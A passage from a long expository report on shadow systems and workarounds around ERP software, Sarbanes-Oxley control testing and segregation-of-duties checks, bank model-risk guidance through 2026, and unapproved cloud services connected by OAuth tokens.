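There are reasons to be cautious about this explanation. Burgess was a general manager at Utilcom, and the general manager of the supply division helped choose the people for the second round of interviews. Some of the evidence also predates R/3. In the first round of interviews, a construction engineer described how the team recorded its use of materials in a paper diary, then copied the diary into a database and a spreadsheet. That arrangement can't have been a reaction to R/3, though it might have been a reaction to R/2. Kerr and colleagues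 considered whether feral systems were simply old tools that people had kept, but they thought power was a more likely explanation because the vast majority of operational managers had considered the Mincom software a very good fit. But people who have lost a good tool may build a replacement regardless of who decided to remove it.

### Which shadow systems depended on the ERP system

A company that wants to remove a shadow system, or move its functions into the ERP system, first needs to know how the two relate. Huber and colleagues studied this in 2012 and 2013 at an insurer, an engineering company and an electronics company in Germany and Switzerland. Three researchers compared the data and functions of each shadow system with those of the company's ERP system. If the two shared all their data and the ERP system could perform all the functions, they called the shadow system dependent.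 If neither the data nor the functions overlapped, they called it independent. They put any system that didn't clearly fit either group in a "grey zone".

They describe 12 systems in detail:

| Relation to the ERP system | Number | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dependent | 3 | A database for preparing offers for special products; a stock control tool that only one warehouse worker used |
| Grey zone | 6 | A program for stamping drawings from the ERP system; an online shop that staff filled with data from the ERP system |
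| Independent | 3 | Tools for building websites and for editing graphics and video |

The researchers chose these 12 to illustrate the categories, so the numbers are not rates. Of all the shadow systems in the study, 64% shared at least some data or functions with the ERP system.

"Dependent" here means only that the two systems overlap, so a company can't tell from the label what would break if one of them changed. The warehouse worker's tool counts as dependent because ERP systems also control stock, but it might have kept working if someone had switched the ERP system off. The online shop is only in the grey zone, yet a change to the data in the ERP system could have left it showing wrong or missing details. To find undocumented dependencies, a company would have to record where each tool gets its data and who uses the results, as well as what the tool does.

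Shadow systems could also connect to one another. The database for special offers worked with a second shadow system that did technical calculations. Another of the 12, an online portal for product documents at the engineering company, had its own roles for who could open what. Someone who reviewed every permission in the ERP system would therefore have missed those in the portal.

### The case for shadow systems

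In *Shadow Systems*, Behrens (2009) returned to Central Queensland University and defended a shadow system called Webfuse. An academic had created it in 1996 to support teaching over the web, and one faculty's staff came to depend on it. Behrens conducted 17 initial interviews with its users, developers and sponsors, and with managers, including some who disapproved of it.

One of Webfuse's most popular functions sent students' results to the ERP system at the end of term. Staff who used the ERP system alone had to read a report line by line to check that every result had gone in. A large course could have 2,000 results, and the sign that a result had failed to go in was easy to miss. With Webfuse, an academic clicked twice and looked at a list of errors. Nobody seems to have measured the error rates, but users said this shadow system made the official record more accurate.

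The Webfuse developers could also add a function soon after someone asked for it. A manager responsible for the ERP system said the central team could not do the same, because the system was large and complex and they had to keep changes to a minimum. A manager in the IT division thought Webfuse would probably have been less successful under the division's control. When academics needed it, their needs were "not even on the priority radar".

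Senior managers worried mostly about suddenly losing a key developer. This is a serious risk for many shadow systems, which may have no documentation. The Webfuse team had largely dealt with it by keeping documentation as complete and current as possible, making sure that no one person had essential knowledge the others lacked, and having formal job descriptions from the university. Webfuse therefore met some of the requirements of oversight rather well, because the university knew that it existed and who was responsible for it. The IT division's separate objection was that it did not control Webfuse.

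Central managers did not always use their authority over Webfuse well. In August 2003 they heard that it was showing inaccurate information and ordered its team to shut parts of it down immediately, although many staff needed those parts to run their courses. Senior academics protested, and the managers reversed the order after learning that the information was correct and that the person who reported the problem had misunderstood something. The managers had known about the system, but apparently acted before anyone had checked its accuracy or asked who relied on it.

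The university later moved Webfuse to the IT division, which assigned members of its team to other projects, and many people doubted that it would survive.

Webfuse is a favourable example, because Behrens worked at the university and chose a popular system that was easy to study. A tool that one person maintains, such as Pete's tracker, is much more vulnerable to losing its maintainer. Even so, the case is good evidence against removing shadow systems on principle. *The Rise and Fall of a Shadow System* (Jones, Behrens and colleagues, 2004) suggests instead using them to identify what is wrong with the official system. A company that deletes a popular tool without asking why people built it loses that information and still has the original problem.

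### What a handful of cases can show

These studies are fairly good evidence about how people come to work around a central system, because they describe particular people, the task they had and what stopped them from doing it officially. They support the idea that staff turn to their own tools when the centre is too slow, and the class lists are the clearest example. The shared login at Manchester fits a broader version of the idea, that people bypass a control because following it takes time. But Alstom used Ravers because its customers required it, and Utilcom's managers hid parts because they wanted to keep them. Quicker central support would have removed the need for only some of these workarounds.

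The studies give much less evidence of how common the workarounds were. *Workarounds in enterprise systems* (White, 2023) lists eleven research projects on the subject, most with about 30 interviewees or fewer. White argues that workarounds may be endemic, since even a small and effectively random group of employees will describe some, but accepts that this is not proof. But the groups were often far from random. Behrens and Sedera chose their university partly because it had shadow systems, and all eleven of their interviewees had used, sponsored or developed one. A researcher who found no workarounds would also have had less to publish. Ignatiadis offers slightly broader evidence, having observed the same kinds of problem, to a smaller extent, at four other companies.

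Any count would also depend on the definition. A senior manager at Utilcom agreed that staff were moving SAP data into spreadsheets and databases, but saw these as "different reporting tools" rather than feral systems. Huber and colleagues cite surveys in which two-thirds of IT managers said shadow systems supported business processes in their organisations. That figure reflects how many managers knew of at least one such system, but doesn't measure how many systems there were or how much harm they did. One of the surveys came from Blue Prism, a company that sells automation software.

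The case studies also rarely compare the ERP system with what it replaced. Before SAP, Alstom kept its service orders on paper, archived them after about a week, and then had trouble finding them. With SAP, staff could correct an old order, even if the login on it belonged to someone else. An ERP system with many workarounds may still give a company more control than it had before. Researchers who later compared companies with and without ERP systems found that those with established systems reported fewer control weaknesses.

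## Control requirements after 2002 and what they achieved

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after large accounting frauds at companies such as Enron and WorldCom. The act made companies publish weaknesses in their financial controls, which allowed researchers to compare them across companies. It also made senior executives personally responsible for the controls over their companies' accounts. By then, many of those controls were settings and permissions in software, but the act did not require companies to list the software they used.

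### What sections 302 and 404 require

A 1977 law against foreign bribery required American companies to maintain accounting controls, but the controls only had to be "cost-effective". According to research cited in *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (Ge and McVay, 2005), this vague phrase weakened the rule considerably. In 2002 Congress left the duty largely unchanged and added requirements to assess the controls and disclose the results.

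Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which took effect in August 2002, requires executives to certify in each quarterly and annual report that they have reported their conclusions about whether the company's controls are effective. They must also disclose significant changes to those controls, and they cannot call the controls effective if they know of a material weakness. Under section 906, an executive who knowingly certifies a report that breaks the requirements can be fined up to $5 million and imprisoned for up to 20 years.

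Section 404 requires managers to assess the controls over financial reporting every year and publish the assessment. The external auditor must also test the controls and give an opinion on them. Larger companies had to comply for financial years ending after 15 November 2004. Before then, auditors had to give an opinion on the financial statements but did not have to test the controls over the process that produced them (Hermanson, Ivancevich and Ivancevich, *IT-Related Material Weaknesses In Internal Control*, 2007).

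The 2004 auditing standard defined a material weakness as a problem that left more than a remote chance that a material error in the accounts would not be prevented or detected. One material weakness was enough for the auditor to declare the company's controls ineffective, and the company had to describe it publicly. Auditors also recorded lesser deficiencies but did not have to describe them in their public reports.

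The test is about possible error in the accounts, so a company could have dozens of tools its IT department didn't know about and still pass, as long as none of them could distort the accounts enough to matter.

### How auditors test the systems behind the accounts

An ERP system can be set to block payment of any invoice that doesn't match a purchase order and a delivery record. To test this control, an auditor could check hundreds of paid invoices by hand, or submit one mismatched invoice and see whether the software rejects it. The single test takes much less work, but it is evidence about the whole year only if nobody changed the program or switched off the setting during that year. Auditors therefore also test general IT controls, which cover access to the system, changes to it and its daily operation.

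For access, an auditor might compare the dates employees left with the dates the company closed their accounts. For changes, the auditor might sample changes from the system's own log and check that each has a request, a test result and an approval by someone other than the programmer. Sampling from the log matters because a sample of approved requests would never include an unapproved change. For operations, the auditor might check that backups ran and that someone had tried restoring one.

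A control can be well designed and still not work. For example, a sensible rule that IT closes a leaver's account within a day fails if nobody tells IT that the person has left. Toor (2023), an auditor at KPMG, notes in *Internal Control of Financial Reporting With ERP* that international standards have auditors evaluate the design of relevant IT controls and test whether they operate effectively.

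Hermanson and colleagues collected examples from companies' disclosures. At Computer Network Technology, staff who should not have had access to the stock accounts could make entries in them, which contributed to material errors in the published figures. Warwick Valley Telephone's accounting software let users post entries to periods the company had already closed. That had not led to any corrections, but it counted as a material weakness because it could have caused a material error. IPIX made no monthly or yearly backups of its systems.

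### Finding conflicting permissions

Segregation of duties is one of the few controls that a company can check by calculation. The company first lists pairs of permissions that no one person should hold:

| Permission | Conflicts with | What one person could do with both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Create a supplier | Release a payment | Invent a supplier and pay it |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Release a payment | Redirect a real supplier's money |
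| Order goods | Confirm delivery | Have the company pay for goods that never arrived |

Next, the checker combines the permissions from all of an account's roles, since an account often has several. It flags the account if the combined set contains both halves of any pair on the list.

Suppose the clerk in the accounts team has a supplier role with three permissions: view suppliers, create a supplier and change bank details. While the manager is on holiday, the clerk also receives a payments role with two permissions: view payments and release a payment. Neither role contains a conflict. Together they have five permissions, which form ten pairs, and two of those pairs are on the list. The clerk can now create a supplier and pay it, or change a supplier's bank details and release the money.

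*n* permissions form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so an account with 200 permissions has 19,900 pairs. Software can check that many almost instantly, but a manager reading a printout cannot.

Now suppose the company releases its payments through its bank's website instead of the ERP system. A checker that reads only the ERP system finds the three supplier permissions, one that reads only the bank's website finds the two payment permissions, and neither finds a conflict. Both reports are correct, but the clerk can still invent a supplier and pay it. To find the conflict, the company has to combine the clerk's permissions from both systems, which requires knowing that two accounts with different usernames belong to the same person. The company also has to know that both systems exist, so the check is only as complete as its inventory of systems.

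Even a complete list of accounts and their permissions may not show what each person can do. Staff may share a login, as they did in Alstom's workshop, or control software that has its own account. If a clerk's account can release payments and the account of the clerk's agent can change bank details, neither account has both permissions, but the clerk controls both accounts.

A flagged pair of permissions shows only that someone could misuse them. A small company may not have enough staff to separate every task, so it might sensibly have someone review all new suppliers each week instead.

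Conflicts of this kind were common among companies that disclosed material weaknesses. In Ge and McVay's sample of 261 such companies, 45 disclosed a weakness in segregation of duties. Zoltek, a manufacturer, reported that some finance and IT staff had unrestricted access to its financial applications, with no independent monitoring. These staff could create, review and process data on purchases, payroll, debt, revenue and stock.

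### Fewer reported weaknesses at companies with ERP systems

Software suppliers promoted ERP systems by arguing that the systems' built-in controls would help companies comply with the new law. *The Impact of Enterprise Resource Planning (ERP) Systems* (Morris, 2011) tested this argument. It compared section 404 reports from companies that had introduced ERP systems between 1994 and 2003 with those from a matched sample of companies that had not.

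The companies with ERP systems were less likely to report control weaknesses, both in general controls, which affect the whole company, and in controls over particular accounts. Haynes and Li (2016), in *Continuous Audit and Enterprise Resource Planning Systems*, note that the difference in Morris's results was mainly in weaknesses of accounting documentation, policies and procedures. This makes sense because a company has to decide how to handle each transaction before it can set up an ERP system.

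This result is compatible with the case studies of workarounds, because staff may share logins and keep private spreadsheets without creating a material weakness.

The software may not have caused the difference, though, because companies choose whether to buy an ERP system. Haynes and Li cite an average cost of between $11 million and $17.5 million, so buyers are likely to have more money than other companies, and perhaps better managers. Those advantages could strengthen controls even without the software, since Ge and McVay found that weak controls usually went with too few resources for accounting, such as a shortage of qualified staff. They searched company filings from August 2002 to November 2004, found 493 material weaknesses at 261 companies, and compared those companies with others in a financial database.

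One version of their statistical model covered 5,077 companies, of which 222 had disclosed a weakness. For otherwise similar companies, the estimates imply that:

- the odds of disclosing a weakness were about 70% lower for a company in the top tenth by return on assets than for one in the bottom tenth;
- the odds were about 60% lower for a company in the top tenth by the book value of its assets than for one in the bottom tenth;
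- the odds were about 65% higher for a company with foreign currency to account for.

Size and profit clearly mattered, but the model as a whole explained little of the difference between companies with weaknesses and those without. Its pseudo-R², a rough measure of fit on which zero means that the model adds nothing, was 1.9%. Matching can remove differences that a researcher measures, such as size, but it cannot easily remove differences in how seriously managers take their accounts. Managers who take them seriously might both buy an ERP system and have fewer weaknesses.

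Companies also disclose only the weaknesses that someone finds. In the same model, the odds of disclosure were about 86% higher for companies with a large audit firm. Ge and McVay suggest that large audit firms may search harder because they have more to lose in court. A low number of reported weaknesses can therefore result from good controls or from an auditor that didn't search hard.

The timing of Morris's study also limits what it can show. The companies introduced their systems between 1994 and 2003, but section 404 reports began only at the end of 2004, so the earliest adopters had about ten years to fix their problems and even the latest usually had a year. If a changeover in 1997 left a company unable to close its books for months, a 2005 report would not show it. A company that went bankrupt or sold itself after a bad changeover would not have filed a report. The study therefore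 provides good evidence about established ERP systems but very little about the first year after a changeover, when several more recent rollouts damaged companies' controls.

Kim, Nicolaou and Vasarhelyi, as summarised by Haynes and Li, found that audits finished sooner at companies with ERP systems, but that this benefit also took time to appear in full.

Brazel and Dang (2008) reported a less favourable finding after comparing companies' accounts before and after ERP adoption. After adoption, companies announced their earnings sooner, but their discretionary accruals grew. Accruals are accounting entries for income or costs that have not yet turned into cash, and many depend on managers' estimates. The discretionary part is what a statistical model cannot explain by the company's ordinary business, and researchers use it as a sign that managers may be adjusting profits. The sign is imperfect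 because a company reorganising around new software may have unusual accruals for honest reasons. Still, an ERP system could plausibly stop a clerk from altering a record while giving senior managers an earlier view of the results and more time to adjust them. Morris's study would not necessarily detect such adjustments.

### Weaknesses in the IT controls themselves

Few of the early disclosures were about technology. Ge and McVay classified only 14 of the 493 weaknesses they studied, or 2.8%, as technology problems. Hermanson and colleagues cite two other counts from the first section 404 reports. In one, 3.5% of disclosures mentioned IT, and in the other, seven of 58 companies with material weaknesses had problems with their information systems. The numbers are low partly because researchers can record an employee's excessive access as a failure of segregation of duties rather than of technology.

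Hermanson and colleagues then looked more closely at 109 companies that had disclosed IT weaknesses, mostly for 2004, and found 254 weaknesses. Access was the largest named category, with 72, followed by system changes, with 32. Another 18 involved documentation, 16 spreadsheets, 15 segregation of duties and 15 disaster recovery plans. Most of the access problems involved employees who could reach programs or data outside their jobs, and several companies reported "unlimited access" to financial applications or data.

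These were fairly small companies, with median revenue of about $180 million, and one researcher sorted all the weaknesses into categories. The study had no comparison group, so we can see from it what went wrong at companies with known problems but not how common those problems were elsewhere.

The companies also reported their remedies, which were restricting access, creating logs, hiring staff and, in some cases, introducing ERP systems. So some companies bought an ERP system because their controls were poor. If companies also did this before 2004, not all buyers were well run to begin with, and the benefit of ERP could be larger than Morris's comparison suggests.

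Banks offer some evidence that control requirements help. A 1991 law had already required US banks to report on their controls every year and independent accountants to check those reports. Banks and insurers made up 22.1% of the companies in Ge and McVay's database but only 9.2% of those with material weaknesses. Ge and McVay attribute the gap to the earlier regulation, which is reasonable, though financial companies differ from manufacturers in many other ways. For instance, most have no inventory to count. Financial companies also accounted for 14.3% of the weaknesses involving segregation of duties, but only 7.6% of all weaknesses.

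### Whether managers read the access lists

People tend to accumulate roles as they change jobs or cover for colleagues. Companies try to correct this with access reviews, in which managers periodically confirm or remove each account's permissions. The access weaknesses that Hermanson and colleagues collected included having no periodic independent review, not reviewing users' profiles, and leaving former employees' access in place.

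Those disclosures show that some companies did not carry out reviews, but there is little direct evidence of how carefully managers did them elsewhere. If a manager approves all 300 lines on a list, every permission may be appropriate, or the manager may not have read the list. The signed form is the same in both cases, and an auditor who checks only for a signature and a date will accept it.

Approval probably becomes routine in many cases. A manager who removes a permission that somebody needs will soon get a complaint, but will probably never hear about an unnecessary permission left in place. The lists may also identify permissions by the software's own codes, which mean little to a sales manager.

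A company could measure the problem by adding a few permissions that are obviously wrong and counting how many the managers remove. Researchers did much the same with spreadsheets, and people working alone found about 60% of the planted errors. If managers caught 60% of wrong permissions at each quarterly review, and the reviews were independent, only 0.4⁴, or about 3%, would remain after a year. But the reviews are unlikely to be independent. A manager who does not understand a permission code in March will probably not understand it in June, so a wrong permission could get through every review.

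### Automated control checks

Software can do some of this work continuously. Haynes and Li describe four types of automated control monitoring. One looks for conflicting permissions, and the others check transactions, master data (lasting records such as supplier details) and application settings.

Siemens tried the idea in its American internal audit department, in a pilot that Alles and colleagues described in 2006. Their monitoring system ran separately from the company's business software and could read it but not change it. They concluded that people had greatly underestimated how much of an auditor's work could become formal rules. Some procedures still needed human judgement, so the auditors had to reorganise their programme to separate these from the procedures that could be formalised. A single wrong setting can also set off many alarms, and staff who receive hundreds of them may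 stop reading. The researchers therefore grouped the alarms and sent each to the person in the relevant role.

Masli and colleagues (2010) found that companies that had installed control-monitoring technology were less likely to report material weaknesses than companies that had not, and their audit fees and audit delays rose by less. Here too, companies that were already careful about controls may have been more likely to buy the software.

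Evidence from individual companies is more detailed but weaker. Toor describes a retail group that moved from disconnected older programs to Oracle's ERP software. Before the move, the group could not monitor who had access to what, and its internal auditors tested only samples of transactions. Afterwards, automated checks covered every transaction and flagged problems such as purchase orders created after the supplier's invoice. Toor reports that audit fees fell from the second year, but gives no amounts and does not name the company. Haynes and Li interviewed ten finance, audit and IT staff who had worked on the rollout at an energy group in Houston. The staff associated the group's ERP system and continuous auditing with more efficient audits and a lower risk of fraud.

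Most of these checks detect a problem after it has happened. Haynes and Li cite research that distinguishes flagging a fraudulent transaction from preventing one. A day's delay in catching a wrong setting may not matter, but by the time a check flags a payment to a false account, the money may be gone.

### Spreadsheets come under control rules

Section 404 also made some companies look at their spreadsheets, because a spreadsheet that calculated a figure in the accounts was part of the process the auditor had to consider. Hermanson and colleagues found 16 spreadsheet weaknesses, including unprotected cells, confusion between versions, and a lack of controls over who could open or change a spreadsheet. Some companies responded with new policies for software that employees build themselves, while others moved the calculation into another system.

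Given how often spreadsheets contain errors, 16 is a small number, probably because the law gave auditors reason to look only at spreadsheets that fed the accounts. Spreadsheets used to set prices or plan staffing could remain as unchecked as before. Regulators went further for banks in 2011.

### Banks list their models

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance that year on "model risk", the risk of loss from relying on a model that is wrong or misused. Bankers usually call the guidance SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve reference number. The models are mostly statistical, such as those that estimate whether a borrower will repay.

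The OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) told each bank to put someone in charge of an inventory of all its models, including those under development or recently retired. Each entry should give the model's purpose, its actual use, any restrictions on that use, the date of its last update, and who was responsible for developing and validating it. The regulators also thought it useful to list each model's inputs, including any from other models, which would reveal many dependencies that nobody would otherwise have written down.

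The OCC also addressed unreported models. Each model had an owner in the business who was to identify new or changed models promptly, and internal auditors were to assess whether the inventory was accurate and complete. The regulators described spreadsheets and small databases built by users as "particularly prone to model risk". As written, this was the fullest inventory requirement for business software up to that point. It covered which models existed, who was responsible for them and what each was for, but not a full record of what each had done.

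### The JPMorgan loss of 2012

Less than a year after the guidance appeared, traders in the London branch of JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office began building a large position in credit derivatives, which are bets on whether companies will repay their debts. According to a letter from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (2013), the portfolio tripled from about $51 billion to $157 billion between January and March 2012, and by December the bank had lost at least $6.2 billion on it.

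The office had a new model for calculating value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a day under ordinary conditions. According to the finance magazine CFO, a risk committee had approved the model, but the bank never upgraded its systems to automate the calculations. Staff did them by hand in spreadsheets. ISG's *The Spreadsheet and the Whale* (2013) quotes the bank's investigation, in which reviewers had described the process as "error prone" and found that people copied and pasted data without enough quality control.

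Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)* quotes a report by Senate investigators, who found that the man who developed the model also ran it, at the request of the portfolio's manager. Some of the model's components were flawed and untested. When the bank introduced it, the calculated risk fell by half overnight. The OCC later called the way the bank put the model into use "shocking".

The bank knew about the model and had reviewed it, so an inventory could have listed its purpose, owner and approval date. But the bank lacked a reliable check that the model in daily use worked as the committee had assumed. The 2011 guidance also covered this problem by calling for strict quality control of a model's code and a log of every change. The bank was supposed to follow those practices and did not.

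At the end of February, another of the bank's models predicted that the office could lose $6.3 billion in a year, which was very close to the eventual loss. A senior risk manager dismissed the result as "garbage". According to the Senate letter, the bank could still have prevented the huge trades of late March if it had heeded this warning. The spreadsheets made the risk look smaller, but they were not solely to blame for the loss.

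### The guidance in force in 2026

The regulators replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes a comprehensive inventory as "common industry practice", whereas SR 11-7 said banks "should" maintain one. Its passage on internal audit no longer mentions checking that the inventory is complete. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable, and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

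The definition of a model is also narrower. The regulators left out simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules. They also left out generative and agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving", and told banks to use their own risk management to decide which controls these tools need. If the clerk in the accounts team worked at a bank, neither the payments spreadsheet nor the agent would normally fall under the guidance.

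One argument for the exclusion is that methods for validating a credit model, such as comparing its predictions with later defaults, do not transfer easily to an agent that reads emails and updates records. A premature rule might also have produced paperwork without much oversight. But the exclusion left a gap while banks were adopting agents. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an article in American Banker, criticized the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many of the problems of agentic AI themselves. According to the consultancy Protiviti, the regulators committed to asking for public comments on AI models later.

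Examiners soon received more specific material. State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September 2026 their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). On 4 November the OCC (2026) published a framework for its own examiners that covers generative and agentic AI, which the agency now calls "super intelligence", following an executive order.

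The OCC suggests classifying a use of AI by what could go wrong and how much authority the bank has given it, not by how advanced the technology is. A simple rule-following agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This approach fits the clerk's agent better than the April definition, which uses a tool's technical type to determine whether the guidance applies.

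*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a framework whose details closely match those of the older inventories. Before deploying an agent, a bank may document what it is for, who can start it, which data and systems it can use, what actions it can take and when a person must review them. The bank's inventory may link these limits to an owner and monitoring arrangements. The framework also treats the breadth of an agent's permissions as a security risk in itself.

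Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC set no new expectations for banks and does not expect them to assess themselves against the framework. An examiner can therefore ask to see an inventory of agents that neither the April guidance nor the November framework requires the bank to keep.

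## Cloud subscriptions and software bots, 2008 to 2024

While auditors were learning to test permissions inside ERP systems, buying software became much easier. A cloud service runs on its supplier's computers, and customers use it through a web browser and usually pay by the month. A team no longer needed a server, an installation or the IT department to get started. It needed only a payment card, and many services were free for the first few users. In 1981 companies had rated budget reviews among their most effective controls on users' computing, but a $30 monthly subscription on a team leader's card is too small for most budget reviews to catch.

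### What a consent click creates

Suppose the accounts team, some years before it builds its agent, subscribes to a cloud service that collects invoices from emails. The service has to read the team's mailbox. The clerk could give it the mailbox password, but then it could do everything the clerk can do there, and the clerk could stop it only by changing the password. Large email providers offer a safer method based on a standard called OAuth, whose widely used second version dates from 2012. The connection takes four steps:

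1. The clerk clicks "Connect", and the invoice service sends the clerk's browser to the company's email provider.
2. The provider checks the clerk's login and shows a list of the permissions the service wants, such as reading messages or seeing contacts.
3. The clerk clicks "Allow". The provider then issues the service an access token, a string of characters that the service attaches to every later request for data.
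4. The access token usually expires within hours, so the provider often issues a refresh token too. The service can exchange this for new access tokens without asking the clerk again.

The service never learns the password, and its permissions can be narrower than the clerk's. The company can also cancel the token without disturbing anyone's login. But the clerk's click lets an outside supplier read the company's mail, and nobody else may need to agree unless an administrator has changed the settings to require approval. Anyone who steals the token can also use it, a problem that later arose with AI agents.

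The token can easily outlast the project. If the team cancels its subscription, the email provider doesn't know that and may go on accepting the token. Providers differ in whether changing the password cancels existing tokens.

The service's access can also continue after the employee leaves. Closing the clerk's email account normally stops the tokens that act for the clerk, but companies sometimes keep a leaver's account open so that colleagues can find old messages. An administrator can also approve a service for the whole company, and that approval does not depend on any one employee's account. The clerk may also have a separate login at the invoice service, and the company's IT department cannot close that login because it does not know the service exists.

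### How many services companies were using

Several vendors of cloud security or monitoring compared the number of cloud services that IT staff thought their organisations used with the number found in the data. *Almost 400 Cloud Apps in Every Enterprise* (Narayanaswamy, 2014) reported figures from Netskope, where Narayanaswamy was chief scientist. *Financial firms gravely underestimate cloud usage, report says* (Hackett, 2015) described Skyhigh Networks' results from its 70 customers in financial services. Cisco published figures in 2015 and January 2016, and Symantec published its *Cloud Security Threat Report* in 2019.

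| Source | Who measured, and what it sold | IT's estimate | Services found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narayanaswamy | Netskope, cloud security | About a tenth of the number found | 397 |
| Hackett | Skyhigh, tracking of cloud use | About 60 | More than 1,000 |
| Cisco, 2015 | Cisco, network equipment and a cloud scanning service | 51 | 730 |
| Cisco, 2016 | Cisco, as above | 91 | 1,220 |
| Symantec | Symantec, security software | 452 | 1,807 |

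All of these companies had a commercial reason to report a large gap, and Cisco did not always describe its numbers carefully. In 2016 it wrote that companies were using "up to 25 times" more services than IT recognised, but its averages give a ratio of about 13. Six months earlier it had predicted that the ratio would reach 20 by the end of 2015. The number of services passed 1,000, as Cisco had also predicted, but the ratio fell slightly because IT staff had raised their estimates.

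Part of the gap comes from different definitions of a cloud service. David Levin, who ran information security at Western Union and was a Skyhigh customer, told Hackett that people did not understand what counted as one. Skyhigh included Facebook and the text-sharing site Pastebin as well as Microsoft Office 365. An IT manager who answered "60" may have been counting only services that held company data or billed the company. Cisco's count for an average customer included 71 financial services, such as banking and tax applications, and employees may have been using some of them for personal business.

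The samples were not random either. Cisco's figures came from customers of its scanning service, and a company is more likely to pay for a scan if it already suspects a problem. Symantec compared survey respondents' beliefs with its own data, which may have come from different organisations. CIO Dive reported that Andras Cser, an analyst at Forrester Research, disagreed with Cisco and estimated that shadow IT averaged 30% to 40%. If he meant a share of all cloud services, the equivalent Cisco figure would be about 93%.

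Government auditors, who had less to gain from a dramatic number, also found incomplete lists. When US inspectors general checked the cloud inventories of 19 federal agencies in 2014, nine agencies lacked an accurate and complete one, according to FEDweek. Federal News Network quotes the inspectors' explanation that agencies had failed to report all of their cloud systems. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Is Not Fully Aware of the Extent of Its Use* (2014) reports that officials at the Environmental Protection Agency were not confident that its offices knew the full extent of their cloud use. Congress had required federal agencies to keep an inventory of their major systems since 2002, so private companies without such a duty probably did no better.

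The direction of the gap is therefore fairly certain, but its size isn't. The scans also show only which services exist, not who is responsible for them or what they may do with the company's data. A scan of the company's network can miss some connections. Once the clerk has linked the invoice service to the mailbox, the two suppliers' computers exchange data directly, without using the company's network. To find that link, someone has to check the email provider's list of services that employees have approved.

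### Why people went around the IT department

Rajiv Gupta, Skyhigh's chief executive, told Hackett that he was explaining cloud risks to the head of information security at a large bank when the man interrupted to say he was taking notes in Evernote, a service he had not approved for the bank. He knew the rules but still used the tool because it helped him work.

*Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 107 studies published between 2000 and 2018 and recorded which causes and effects each one discussed. Shortcomings in the official systems and poor alignment between the IT department and the rest of the business each appeared in 41% of the studies. The IT department's slowness appeared in 21%. These percentages measure how often researchers discussed each cause, not how often it occurred in companies. Still,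 they fit the ERP case studies, in which slowness was only part of the explanation.

One result in the review complicates even that account. Haag and colleagues compared people who used a shadow system with people who did not, and found no difference in how useful the two groups considered the official system. They concluded that improving the official system would probably not stop people from using shadow ones. The class lists at Central Queensland University, which took 26 steps to produce, are evidence to the contrary. Perhaps almost everyone looks for an alternative when the official system is very bad, but the choice depends on individual taste and ambition when it is adequate.

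In one study that Klotz and colleagues cite, 80% of employees who violated IT standards did not know they were doing so. In another, four of nine organisations had no policy that covered shadow IT.

The studies described benefits about as often as harms. A third mentioned productivity gains, and a third mentioned security or privacy risks. People's jobs affected which of these they noticed. In one set of interviews about cloud services, all ten IT managers raised security threats, but only four of ten business managers did. Only 15% of the studies covered the risk that a system fails after its developer leaves, which had been senior managers' main worry about Webfuse.

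### What happened to 27 systems after discovery

Fürstenau, Rothe and Sandner (2020), in *Leaving the Shadow*, traced what happened to 27 shadow systems, mostly in medium-sized and large organisations based in Germany and Switzerland. They conducted 35 interviews with people who had built, used, paid for or overseen the systems. For each system, they recorded technical weaknesses, such as an outdated platform or a poor connection to other systems, and social weaknesses, such as dependence on one employee or on an unreliable supplier. They also recorded how widely people used the system, how much its task mattered, how strict the company's IT policies were, and whether the business unit and the IT department trusted each other.

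| What happened | Systems | Usual conditions | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phased out, with no successor | 4 | Both kinds of weakness, few users, unimportant task | A route-finding computer for refuse trucks |
| Replaced | 11 | Both kinds of weakness, few users, important task | A spreadsheet tool for pricing reinsurance |
| Taken over by IT | 4 | No serious weakness, many users, important task, strict policies | A system supplying market data to a bank |
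| Left with the business unit, in the open | 8 | No serious weakness, important task, relaxed policies | A simulation of natural disasters at a reinsurer |

The "usual conditions" fit 22 of the 27 systems because the researchers excluded any combination that occurred only once. One of the eight systems in the last row is doubtful because, according to the case description, a more advanced ERP system replaced it.

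The truck computer had several weaknesses that combined. A recycling company's local subsidiary hired a consultant to provide it after the IT department showed no interest in developing one. The consultant had quoted too low a price, the software firm went bankrupt, and the underlying platform soon became outdated. The company had a large ERP project coming and did not think the task important enough to justify another system in the meantime. Most systems that were abandoned or replaced had both technical and social problems. The researchers suggest that an organisation can often make up for weakness in one area with strength in the other.

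The number of users mattered because a popular system is hard to remove. Only two of the eight widely used systems came to an end. For sound systems with important tasks, the outcome then depended in large part on company policy. The bank with the market data system had a strict policy of centralising scattered systems, so its IT department took the system over. Another bank had relaxed rules, and its marketing unit kept control of a customer database after it was discovered. The IT department added the database to its list of applications but could not persuade the unit to explain its requirements.

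The researchers found trust between the business unit and the IT department in only four cases, and all four systems were replaced. At an IT services company, an employee had built a planning database whose disordered structure contributed to serious planning errors. The company involved the employee in creating the successor instead of treating the old database as an offence, and the employee was willing to share what they knew. This is encouraging, but four cases cannot show that trust produces better replacements. The researchers also relied on one person's account for most systems, and they could study only systems that people were willing to discuss. People whose systems were closed might also remember the faults more clearly than people whose systems survived.

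### Bans, approved alternatives and shared responsibility

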